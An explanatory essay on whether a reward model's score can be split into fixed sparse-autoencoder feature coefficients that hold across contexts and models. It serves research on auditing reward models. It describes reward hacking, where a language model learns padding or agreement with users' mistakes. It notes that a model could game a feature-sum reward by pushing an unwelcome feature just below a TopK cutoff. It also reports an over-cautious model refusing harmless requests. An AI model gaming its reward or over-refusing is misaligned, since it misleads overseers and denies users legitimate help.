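# Does a feature's effect on reward stay the same across contexts and reward models?

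## How a reward score is split into feature contributions

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people would like more. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people cannot grade every answer a language model produces during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect a limited number of human comparisons of responses, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives extra points for padding or for agreeing with the user's mistakes, the language model will learn to pad and to agree, a well-known problem called reward hacking.

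Such habits can't be seen from the score alone. Several research groups have therefore started to split the score into a sum with one term for each recognisable feature of the response. Each term is the strength of the feature multiplied by a fixed weight. A citation might have a positive weight, for example, and an insult a negative one. How well these weights work as a general guide to what raises or lowers the reward depends on whether they stay the same across prompts and reward models.

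### From comparisons to a score

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that annotators usually find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to score either one, and that their comparisons are often more reliable. So each training example consists of a prompt, the response the annotator chose and the one they rejected. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952.

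The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it as follows. Each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ, a positive number, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = e^(rᵢ), and divide top and bottom by e^(rᵢ):

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising, on average over the data,

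loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two responses have equal scores, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The gradient on the network's weights is scaled by 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the other's. Pairs the model ranks the wrong way therefore move the weights most, and pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly move them. This is logistic regression on reward differences.

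The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. Since both responses answer the same prompt, adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A 3.1 on one prompt and a 2.4 on another therefore do not show that the first response is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility for this reason. Similarly, if both responses to a prompt have some property to the same degree, it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels, so that pair contains no information about how much the property contributes to the score.

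As for the network itself, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove the output layer that predicts words, and put in its place a linear projection from the final hidden state to a single number. The language model underneath can be anything from 350 million parameters to 70 billion. The hidden state is a list of numbers, a vector, which the network computes at the last token once it has processed the whole prompt and response. In an 8-billion-parameter model it typically has 4,096 entries. Write h for this vector. The reward head, the new final layer, consists of a weight vector w of the same length and a single constant b, and the score is

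R = w·h + b

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. All the nonlinear computation happens in producing h. Everything that follows depends on the last step being a weighted sum.

### The sparse autoencoder

The 4,096 entries of w give the weight of each entry of h in the reward, but these weights explain little because a single entry of h rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Researchers therefore first rewrite h in terms of a much larger set of directions, which they hope correspond to nameable things. They do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network with an encoder and a decoder.

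The encoder turns h into a long list of activations f₁, f₂, …, one for each feature in the dictionary. It subtracts a baseline vector b_dec from h, multiplies the result by a matrix, adds a bias and sets any negative values to zero. Then comes the TopK rule: keep the k largest values and set all the others to zero. The decoder goes the other way. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, which is a vector as long as h, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their activations:

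ĥ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b_dec

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the squared distance between ĥ and h. Nobody specifies in advance what the directions should mean. After training, a researcher, or more often another language model, labels a feature based on the texts on which it is most active.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues introduced the TopK version for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), where they trained a dictionary of 16 million features on the hidden states of GPT-4. Earlier SAEs kept the number of active features low by penalising the size of the activations, which also shrank them all towards zero. TopK sets the number directly, so it needs no penalty. Many dictionaries are far smaller. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses four features per dimension and k = 64 by default, which for a vector of 4,096 entries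 would mean 16,384 features, with at most 64 active on any one input.

A feature's reward per unit of activation depends on the length of its SAE direction dᵢ. If the decoder doubled dᵢ and the encoder halved the activation fᵢ, their product would stay the same, but the reward per unit of activation would double. SAE developers prevent this by rescaling every direction to length 1 during training. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, does so after every batch.

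A feature's label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automated test gave a high score to the explanation that it stood for the word "stop" in general. An auditor who trusted this label would expect the feature to matter in many texts where it is not active. They add that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

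### Deriving the coefficient

With a linear head and an SAE in hand, the split takes three lines. The SAE does not reproduce h perfectly, so write e for what it misses:

h = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b_dec + e

Put this into the reward head:

R = w·(Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b_dec + e) + b

The dot product of w with a sum is the sum of the dot products, and the activations are plain numbers that can move outside:

R = Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + (w·b_dec + b) + w·e

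The coefficient of feature i is ωᵢ = w·dᵢ, and c is the constant in the middle of the formula. Dropping the error term leaves the reconstructed reward, Σ ωᵢ fᵢ + c. A response's scorecard is its list of terms ωᵢ fᵢ. Only the activations fᵢ and the error depend on the text, since w is fixed once the reward model is trained and dᵢ is fixed once the SAE is trained. Nadaf (2026) derives the same formula in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models, and notes that one can compute w·dᵢ without running the model on any text.

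An SAE can reconstruct h well overall and still miss the part that the head weighs heavily, in which case the feature contributions add up to the wrong score. One remedy is to add (w·h − w·ĥ)² to the SAE's training loss. This term equals (w·e)², where e is the reconstruction error h − ĥ, so it penalises errors along the one direction that affects the score.

As a toy example in two dimensions, suppose w = (0.6, −0.8), b and the baseline are both zero, and the dictionary has three features with the invented labels below.

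| Feature | Direction | Coefficient | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cites a source | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| wordiness | (0, 1) | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| British spelling | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which matches w·h with h = (2, 0.5). British spelling has a coefficient of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0 because its direction is at a right angle to w, so its term in the sum would be zero however strongly a response activated it. Since w and the feature directions all have length 1 in this example, each coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the feature's direction and w.

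In the same toy case, activations of 4/3 for citing a source, 0 for wordiness and 5/6 for British spelling also produce h = (2, 0.5) and a reward of 0.8. Now citing a source accounts for the whole reward, and there is no wordiness penalty. When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, the same vector can be written in many such ways, and the encoder determines which one is used to split the reward. The features' contributions to the 0.8 can therefore change even though their coefficients stay the same.

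Related methods differ in where they put the SAE. *SAFER* (2025) applies one to a reward model's hidden activations to look for safety-related features. *SparseRM* builds a lightweight reward model out of SAE directions. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward head directly on feature activations, so the score is a weighted sum of features from the start and each feature's coefficient is a learned weight.

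### Coefficient, contribution and effect

The coefficient ωᵢ, the activation fᵢ and the contribution ωᵢ fᵢ are easy to confuse. The coefficient is fixed for a given reward model and dictionary, so it is 0.6 for citations in every response. The contribution also depends on how strongly the response activates the feature. It is 1.2 for the response in the table, and would be 0.6 for a response that activates the feature half as strongly. Because activations are never negative, a contribution either has the same sign as the coefficient or is zero.

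The effect is the change in reward when somebody actually adds the property to the text or takes it out. Suppose an editor deletes the citations from the response in the table. The citation feature falls from 2 to 0. The clauses that introduced the sources disappear as well, so wordiness falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the new reward is −0.2. The citations had an effect of 1.0, against a contribution of 1.2. In another response with the same activations the sources might be bare footnote numbers, whose removal leaves the wordiness alone, and there the effect would be the full 1.2. In general

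change in R = ωᵢ Δfᵢ + Σ ωⱼ Δfⱼ + w·Δe

where Δ marks a change and the sum covers all the other features. The coefficient fixes only the multiplier in the first of these terms.

Edits to real text often have this problem. A reply under *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, a LessWrong post on this kind of analysis, gives the example of shortening a completion to test the effect of length and also removing the punctuation at the end of the sentence. The TopK rule causes the same problem mechanically. It keeps only k features active, so a feature that enters the top k pushes another out, and the displaced feature's contribution drops to zero even if the words that activated it are still there.

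The reason, according to Nadaf, is that the decomposition is linear but the computation that produces h is not. He also measured the gap between contributions and effects, though for network layers rather than SAE features. For each of the 64 attention and feed-forward blocks in two reward models, he calculated the block's contribution to the score. He then replaced the block's output on a preferred response with its output on the rejected one, ran the rest of the network again and recorded how much the score changed. If contributions predicted effects well, ranking the blocks by either measure should give a similar order. The average rank correlation was −0.256 on Skywork-Reward, a widely used open model, and −0.027 on a second model, ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last feed-forward block had the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but replacing the first caused the largest change, 30.31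 points. Nadaf tested only one pair of responses for each of three quality dimensions, so the exact figures are weak evidence, but they do show that a block's contribution can differ greatly from its effect.

If the SAE sits directly before the reward head, with no normalisation step in between, erasing fᵢ dᵢ from h lowers the score by exactly the feature's contribution, ωᵢ fᵢ, because the remaining computation is linear. This experiment will always give the same result, so it tests only the algebra above. Learning about a feature's effects requires changing the text or an earlier layer.

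### The claim in *IR³* and four ways to read it

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding and removing reward hacking in a language model after RLHF, describes the coefficient in the strongest terms. It calls ωᵢ a "fixed global coefficient" that indicates each feature's "universal contribution". An active feature raises the reward if ωᵢ is positive and lowers it if ωᵢ is negative. The method assumes no access to the original reward model. It uses responses from the language model before and after RLHF to train a new reward network to pick out the "after" response from a set of candidates, then applies a TopK SAE to the vector just before that network's linear head.

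A feature's contribution, as defined above, can hardly be universal, because it varies with the feature's activation. Beigi and colleagues recognise this, and their diagnosis averages contributions over examples of hacked responses and flags features whose average is more than two standard deviations above normal. They make a stronger assumption when they divide the reward into a clean part and a hacking part, then retrain the language model on the clean part alone or with the hacking part as a penalty. A flagged feature then no longer adds to the reward on any prompt, even where the behaviour was right, as a refusal sometimes is.

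An auditor would want the universal reading to be true because it would make reward models easier to check. Beigi and colleagues complain that these models are opaque, so nobody can tell which shortcuts drive the high scores. If each feature had the same coefficient in every context, the auditor could sort the 16,384 features of a typical dictionary by coefficient, which takes almost no compute to calculate, then read the labels at both ends of the list and judge each one once. The auditor wouldn't need to look for the unusual prompt on which a harmless feature turns harmful, and correcting a coefficient once would correct it in every context. If the coefficients also carried over to other reward models, the next audit could start from the findings of the last.

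But "universal" can mean at least four things:

1. The multiplier is the same number on every input.
2. The property that the feature's label names has the same effect on the reward in every context.
3. The property has the same effect whichever preference dataset the reward model learned from.
4. The property has the same effect in every reward model that developers train for the same purpose.

The multiplier is the same on every input by construction, because it is the dot product of two fixed vectors. The derivation does not cover contexts, other datasets or other models, so the remaining three readings need separate evidence.

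Showing that a feature influences reward consistently across contexts requires evidence about its effects, because those can vary even when ωᵢ is constant. A property may activate its feature strongly in one kind of conversation and weakly in another, or it may activate different other features alongside it.

Because w is fit to particular comparisons, it may differ between datasets. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if most of the preferred responses in a dataset happen to be detailed or polite, Bradley-Terry training may raise the weight of detail or politeness globally, even for samples where it is irrelevant. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but if it is right, a constant multiplier may reflect only what one group of annotators was shown.

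Comparing feature contributions across reward models requires matching the features first, because feature 512 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 512 in another. The models' scores also have different units. In Nadaf's measurements, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses was between 4.5 and 9.4 points on Skywork-Reward, depending on the kind of comparison, and between 0.02 and 0.10 on ArmoRM. Raw coefficients are therefore unlikely to agree across models, though their signs or order might. If a property's effect varies with context inside each model, its effect "in a model" is an average over some set of prompts, so two models may seem to disagree only because the prompts were different.

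## When one coefficient can hold in every context

Suppose the developers of a chat assistant want it to refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones. They would like a reward model that gives these scores:

| | Refuses | Complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | +1 | −1 |
| Harmless request | −1 | +1 |

Refusing raises the reward by 2 when the request is harmful and lowers it by 2 when the request is harmless, so no single number describes its effect. A weighted sum with fixed coefficients can still reproduce the table exactly, but only if the dictionary contains the right features. The meaning of the coefficients also depends on which dictionary is used.

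### Separate features and conjunctive features

Take a dictionary with just two features. H is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if the response is a refusal. The score is

R = c + aH + bF

Replacing a compliant answer with a refusal changes F from 0 to 1, so the reward changes by b whatever the value of H. To match the table, b would have to be 2 in the top row and −2 in the bottom row, so no choice of coefficients works.

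Training will still settle on some value of b. Suppose every training pair contains a refusal and a compliant answer, and the annotators always follow the table. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when σ(b), the predicted probability that the refusal wins, equals the share of pairs with a harmful request. If half the requests are harmful, b is 0. If one in ten is harmful, b = ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, and if nine in ten are, b = +2.2. The annotators followed the same rule in all three cases, so b reflects only the mix of prompts, and an auditor can't learn the rule from it.

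The way out is a conjunctive feature, one that is active only when two conditions hold together. Call it HF, which is 1 for a refusal of a harmful request and 0 otherwise. Now

R = 1 − 2H − 2F + 4HF

gives the right score in all four cells. A refusal of a harmful request, for instance, scores 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1. The coefficient of refusal is −2, although refusing raises the reward by 2 on harmful requests. There, the edit that switches on F also switches on HF, and the two changes add up to −2 + 4 = 2.

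The −2 isn't a fact about the reward either. A dictionary might have a feature G for harmless requests instead of H, with its own conjunctive feature GF. Then

R = −1 + 2G + 2F − 4GF

produces the same four scores, and refusal has a coefficient of +2. An auditor who sorted the features by coefficient would find refusal near the bottom of one list and near the top of the other, for reward models that never disagree about a response. In each formula the coefficient of refusal is its effect in the context where the conjunctive feature stays off, which means harmless requests in the first formula and harmful ones in the second.

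### Moving the context into the feature

The same rewards also have a form that an auditor can read directly. Replace F and HF with two narrower features: P is active for a refusal of a harmful request and Q for a refusal of a harmless one. Then

R = 1 − 2H + 2P − 2Q

Each coefficient now equals its feature's effect. In the hidden vector, P's direction is the sum of the old directions for F and HF, so its dot product with the reward head is −2 + 4 = 2. (An SAE would rescale the direction to length 1 and increase the activation to compensate.) The effect of refusing still depends on the context, but now the context affects which feature is active instead of changing the coefficient.

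For any finite set of contexts, some dictionary exists in which every coefficient is universal. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one feature for each cell of the table, and the coefficients are the four rewards. The claim that coefficients are universal therefore means little unless someone states how specific the features may be. Very specific features are also impractical for an auditor, because there can be too many to read. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations and twenty have over a million, which is far more than the 16,384 features of a typical dictionary.

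SAE training favours narrow features of this kind because they make the representation sparser, and it often leaves the broad label in place. The first dictionary needs both F and HF to represent a refusal of a harmful request, while the re-cut one needs only P. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. A general feature doesn't activate when a more specific one does, and the specific feature's direction includes the general feature's direction.

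Absorption first appeared in a toy model with four known features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the SAE's unit for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction for feature 1 became the sum of the two features' directions. Absorption provably lowers the SAE's training loss in this hierarchical setup, so we should expect a well-trained SAE to do it.

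Chanin and colleagues' main example from a real model is about spelling. In an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing it had no significant effect once its "starts with S" component had been taken out. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not eliminate it.

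None of these SAEs was trained on a reward model, but the same cause applies to any SAE trained to keep few features active. In the refusal example, absorption would leave an SAE with P and a leftover feature that is active on all other refusals. Someone labelling the leftover feature from the examples that activate it most strongly might well call it "refusal". Its coefficient of −2 would be correct for every response on which it is active, but an auditor relying on the label would think the coefficient also applied to the harmful requests.

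An experiment by Beigi and colleagues may have succeeded because the features it penalized were narrower than their labels. They examined a language model that RLHF had made too cautious and flagged 19 features as responsible, seven of which they group as explicit refusal templates. Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. A penalty on a feature for refusals in general should have lowered both rates. Like Q, the flagged features may have been active mostly on harmless requests. Unflagged features may instead have kept rewarding appropriate refusals, or the penalty for straying from the original model may have preserved them.

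### Terms that depend only on the prompt

The training data cannot determine the coefficient of H at all, because H is the same for both responses in a pair and its term cancels. The refusal's lead on a harmful request is

(1 − 2 − 2 + 4) − (1 − 2) = 2

and it would still be 2 if the coefficient of H were 0 or +48. With +48, refusing a harmful request would score 51 and complying would score 49. Every comparison would come out as before, with the same probability. The coefficients of F and HF are different, because the data fix the lead of a refusal on each kind of request: F must contribute −2 on harmless requests, and F and HF together must contribute +2 on harmful ones.

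Beigi and colleagues prove a general version for their own way of training a reward network. For a prompt x and candidates τ₀ to τ_K, the network's probability for candidate i is

exp(R(x, τᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(x, τⱼ))

With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Two reward functions R and R′ give the same probabilities for all sets of candidates if and only if R′(x, τ) = R(x, τ) + f(x), where f may be any function of the prompt (their Corollary A.2). Adding f(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(f(x)), which cancels. Conversely, equal probabilities imply equal odds between any two candidates, and the logarithm of those odds is the difference between their rewards. R and R′ therefore agree on the difference between any two responses to a prompt, so R′ − R is the same for all responses to that prompt and can depend only on the prompt.

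The corollary guarantees that reward differences within a prompt can be recovered in principle. The two formulas for refusal show that this guarantee doesn't cover how a dictionary divides a difference among features.

An arbitrary f(x) does no harm when training a language model, because it doesn't change the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. But it can affect an audit like that of Beigi and colleagues, which flags features with unusually high contributions on hacked responses. Suppose most of those responses answer questions about medication. A feature for that topic would be unusually active on them, so the auditor would flag it if its coefficient were positive but not if it were negative. Comparisons within a prompt never determine that coefficient, so its sign depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's starting weights.

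### The condition for an additive score

Economists and decision analysts have long studied when a sum of separate terms can represent a person's preferences. The key condition is mutual preferential independence, which Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*. In their account, each option has a level on each of several attributes. A group of attributes is preferentially independent if a person's preferences among combinations of levels in that group, with the other attributes held fixed, don't depend on those fixed levels. Mutual preferential independence means that every group of attributes is preferentially independent.

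With three or more attributes, and some technical conditions such as continuity, a value function of the form

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Smith and Dyer credit the result to Gerard Debreu's paper of 1960 and to Keeney and Raiffa's textbook of 1976. Two attributes need an extra requirement called the hexagon condition, as Wakker (1991) notes in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures*.

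The refusal example fails at the simplest step. Its attributes are the kind of request and whether the response refuses it. People prefer refusal when the request is harmful and compliance when it is harmless. No rescaling of the score can fix this, because the order of preference reverses.

The condition also covers trade-offs between attributes, where a violation is easier to miss. Suppose annotators prefer longer answers and cited answers, whatever the question. Each attribute satisfies the condition on its own, but the pair violates it if annotators would choose a short cited answer over a long uncited one for a legal question and make the opposite choice for a bedtime story. A sum with the same terms on every prompt cannot represent these choices, even though both coefficients would have the right sign everywhere.

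Reward models need a somewhat weaker condition than the theorem does, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The effects of a response's attributes only have to add up within each prompt and be the same across prompts. If the effects differ between prompts, developers can add conjunctive features or let the weights depend on the prompt, as some reward models do.

Preferential independence concerns only which option people prefer. A reward model must also reproduce how often they prefer it, so the sizes of the differences in reward matter. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, point out that taking the exponential of an additive value function turns the sum into a product without changing the ranking of any two options. The two forms are therefore equivalent for ranking options but not for a reward model, because the exponential changes the sizes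 of the differences.

Smith and Dyer give an example in which the value of a life is q × √l × u(c), where q is quality of life, l is years lived and c is annual consumption. The attributes are mutually preferentially independent, since the logarithm of this product is a sum. With u(c) held at 1, improving q from 0.2 to 1 adds 0.8 × √2 = 1.13 to the value of a 2-year life and 0.8 × √50 = 5.66 to the value of a 50-year life. Better health always raises the value, but by five times as much over 50 years as over 2. Ruling out such differences requires a further assumption, called difference independence, that how strongly a person prefers an improvement in one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others.

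Beigi and colleagues interpret a positive coefficient as meaning that the feature raises the reward when active. This interpretation concerns only the sign, but an auditor who ranks features by the size of their coefficients needs the stronger assumption. Some theorists object that statements about strength of preference have no clear meaning because they don't correspond to any choice a person could make. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who would have answered a question about strength of preference "by asking what it meant". Bradley-Terry gives it one meaning, by treating a preference as stronger when annotators choose the preferred response more often. In his 1960 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, republished as Debreu (2013), Debreu also derives a numerical scale for random choice from the geometrical result he uses for independent attributes.

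The scorecard is also stricter than the additive value function because each of its terms is a fixed multiple of the activation, while the functions vᵢ may have any shape. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a person who prefers three pairs of pants to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of pants. No fixed value per item can account for both choices, but an additive function can if the fourth pair of pants is worth less than the first. Likewise, if a third citation adds less than the first, the activation of a citation feature has to level off, or the coefficient will be too high for answers with many citations.

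### Features that occur together

A feature's coefficient and its effect on reward can have opposite signs even in a model with no conjunctions (features that combine two properties). For example, a reward model might have coefficients of −0.1 for a bulleted list, +0.5 for step-by-step guidance and −0.6 for an impersonal tone, with each feature active at strength 1 when present. In a reply about assembling a bookcase, turning the prose into a list also makes the guidance step-by-step, so the reward rises by 0.4. In a letter of condolence, the same edit makes the tone impersonal, so the reward falls by 0.7. All three coefficients are the same in both contexts.

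Training data also cannot determine the separate coefficients of features that always occur together. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, but every accurate answer in the dataset is formal and every inaccurate one is informal. If accurate answers should score 1 point higher than inaccurate ones, any coefficients for accuracy and formality that sum to 1 fit equally well, such as 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 2 and −1.

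Gradient descent reaches one of these pairs of coefficients for reasons unrelated to the annotators. If the hidden vectors are held fixed, each training comparison adds to w a multiple of the chosen vector minus the rejected one. If accuracy and formality have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always increase by equal amounts, every update adds the same amount to both coefficients, so a head that starts at zero ends with 0.5 for each. On new prompts where an accurate answer may be informal, the model gives accuracy only half the reward it should and gives the other half to formality, even when the answer is inaccurate.

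### TopK competition and reconstruction error

The TopK rule lets a newly active feature displace a weaker one, which can make the scorecard depend on context even if the reward does not. Suppose a joke has a coefficient of 0.3 and appears with activation 1 in two responses. In the first, it displaces an apology with coefficient −0.4 and activation 0.9. The scorecard's reconstructed reward gains 0.3 from the joke and loses the apology's −0.36, so it rises by 0.66. In the second, the joke displaces a worked example with coefficient 0.5 and activation 0.9, so the reconstructed reward gains 0.3 but loses 0.45, a fall of 0.15.

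The reward model doesn't use the TopK rule. If the joke changes the hidden vector only by adding its own direction, the true reward rises by exactly 0.3 in both responses. The apology and the worked example are still in h, but the SAE now counts them as part of the error e, and the term w·e makes up the difference. The distortion is therefore harmless as long as the original reward model gives the scores. It can do harm in the method of Beigi and colleagues, which retrains the language model on a sum of feature contributions without the error term. The language model could then raise its score by pushing an unwelcome feature just below the cut-off while the text still contains it.

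JumpReLU, an alternative activation rule, avoids this competition by giving each feature its own threshold. Whether a feature is active therefore does not depend on how many others are stronger, and the number of active features varies from text to text.

The error also contributes to the reward for reasons unrelated to the cut-off, and its contribution can be large. If h has length 10, the reward head w has length 1 and the reward is 1, the part of h along w makes up 1% of h's squared length. An SAE could therefore capture 99% of the squared length and lose the entire reward, unless its training penalised errors in that direction.

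Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE errors are partly predictable. They ran published SAEs on the hidden states of three language models, using about 247,000 positions from 300 text passages, and fitted linear regressions to predict each SAE's error from the hidden vector it was reconstructing. On held-out text, the regressions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE, and typically 70% to 95% of the variance in its size. Errors this predictable may not average out over many responses, as random errors mostly would.

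For a reward model, such regularity would make part of the missing reward systematic. If the SAE's error e is roughly a fixed matrix B times h, then the missing reward w·e is roughly w·Bh, another weighted sum of the entries of h. The SAE would consistently leave out the same parts of the score, and a property that depended on them would have an effect very different from what you would expect from its coefficient.

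A larger SAE may not fix this. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes and found that the larger ones mostly had high error on the same text as the smaller ones. If that is also true of reward models, the scorecard will be reliable in some contexts and unreliable in others, and a larger SAE won't fix most of the unreliable ones. But they studied ordinary language models on general text, and the size of the error was much harder to predict in the last few layers. A reward SAE is usually trained on the last layer, so their result is a reason to measure w·e in each kind of context, not an estimate of its size.

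### Normalisation and the choice of layer

So far each coefficient has been a simple dot product, because the SAE sat directly before the reward head. Many language models have one more step at that point: they divide the final hidden vector by a measure of its own size. If the SAE reads the vector before this normalisation, the reward becomes, up to constants,

R = w·h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. A feature's multiplier is now ωᵢ / ‖h‖, which changes whenever any other feature makes the vector longer or shorter.

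When the vector is normalised before the reward is computed, even a feature with a coefficient of zero can change the reward. If w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), then h has length 5 and the reward is 3/5 = 0.6. Adding one unit of a feature with direction (0, 1) gives h = (3, 5), and the reward falls to 3/√34 = 0.51. If h starts at (−3, 4) instead, the same addition raises the reward from −0.6 to −0.51. The feature moves the reward towards zero in both cases, so it seems harmful in good responses and helpful in bad ones. Training the SAE on the normalised vector removes this problem.

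Liu and Deng (2026) meet the same difficulty in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* when they work out which words a feature makes a language model more likely to produce. They multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which is the same calculation as w·dᵢ with a vector for each word in place of the reward head. To avoid running the model, they normalise each direction separately, but acknowledge that the model normalises the whole vector.

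When an SAE reads a middle layer of the reward model, many nonlinear steps lie between its features and the reward, so no fixed coefficient exists. The nearest equivalent is the slope, the rate at which the reward changes as a feature's activation increases very slightly, and it can differ for every input.

The refusal example shows how. Suppose that a middle layer has separate features for a harmful request (a) and a refusal (b), and that a later layer computes max(0, a + b − 1), which is zero unless both are fairly strong. If the final score is

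R = 1 − 2a − 2b + 4 max(0, a + b − 1)

then it reproduces the table at the start of this section. For a clearly harmless request, a = 0, the slope of the reward with respect to refusal is −2. For a clearly harmful one, a = 1, the slope is +2. The later layer has built the conjunctive feature that the middle layer lacks, so an SAE at the final layer could find it and give it a constant coefficient.

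For a borderline request, the slope is misleading even for that one input. With a = 0.5, the reward falls from 0 to −1 as b goes from 0 to 0.5, then returns to 0 as b goes from 0.5 to 1. A full refusal therefore leaves the reward unchanged, but the slope at no refusal is −2, which would predict a drop of 2. An auditor who used middle-layer slopes would need to check them by changing the activation and running the remaining layers.

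Liu and Deng's results suggest that the choice of layer matters a lot for readings taken from the weights alone. They measured the share of features whose direction, multiplied by the output matrix, gave a coherent cluster of words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was close to zero in the first layers and rose to over 50% in the last. In the two Gemma-2 models, it was high at both ends and lower in the middle. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to embed input words and to predict output words, so a high share in its early layers may only reflect the input words.

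Liu and Deng then checked the readings by setting features to zero, one at a time, in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For 100 coherent features per layer, they measured how much the score of the predicted word changed, and compared this with the change from zeroing a feature of similar strength that pointed to no coherent cluster. The coherent feature caused the larger change in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer. So the weights can identify features that affect the output, even with further layers in between. But they tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most strongly, so the test would not have detected a slope that reverses in another context.

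## Experiments that change features inside a reward model

A test could detect such a reversal by making the same change to a feature in several contexts and comparing the resulting changes in reward. Researchers have intervened on SAE features in reward models by rescaling a coefficient, setting activations to zero, penalising groups of features during retraining, and using features to choose which training pairs to alter. How much an edit can reveal depends partly on whether there are nonlinear layers between the SAE and the score.

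### Rescaling a coefficient in SARM

SARM is a reward model that Zhang and colleagues built on SAE features. They trained a TopK SAE on the hidden states halfway through a Llama-3 model, then replaced all the later layers with a reward head. The head takes the SAE activations as input rather than a reconstruction of the hidden vector, so the breakdown of the reward into feature contributions has no error term.

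During reward training, they froze the SAE's encoder but kept training the layers below it. A feature's coefficient therefore can't vary with the prompt, but training can change when the feature is active. For example, the lower layers can learn to activate a feature only for refusals of harmful requests.

A comparison of layers suggests that an additive score needs this kind of preparation. Zhang and colleagues placed the SAE at different layers of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested each version on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses covering factuality, mathematics, safety and other areas. The score rose from 36.2 with the SAE at layer 7 to 53.6 at layer 10 and 62.5 at layer 14. It hardly changed after that, with 64.2 at layer 21 and 62.9 at layer 28, the last layer. So fixed coefficients worked badly on features from early layers and about equally well on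 features from the middle layer upwards. The comparison is confounded, because a version with a lower SAE also has fewer layers, and a smaller network might do worse with any kind of head.

Their best version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6, against 72.5 for the best other model they compared, so fixed coefficients evidently don't have to reduce accuracy. But when they replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised one of the same size, the model still scored 68.4. Most of the accuracy therefore doesn't require the features that the SAE found in the original language model, and a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a feature's label describes it well.

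The published examples have coefficients of similar size: +8.01 × 10⁻⁴ for calculations and programming, +7.06 × 10⁻⁴ for ethical considerations, −8.28 × 10⁻⁴ for "derogatory and offensive" and −8.77 × 10⁻⁴ for "harmful actions and advice". The signs are what most people would hope for, but the labels cover mixed material. The texts that activate the derogatory feature include a bar joke about national stereotypes and advice on living under aliases, and the same coefficient applies to both. A sentence praising reusable code is among the examples for both the programming feature and a "general advice" feature (+7.63 × 10⁻⁴), so a response that ends with that sentence gains reward from both features.

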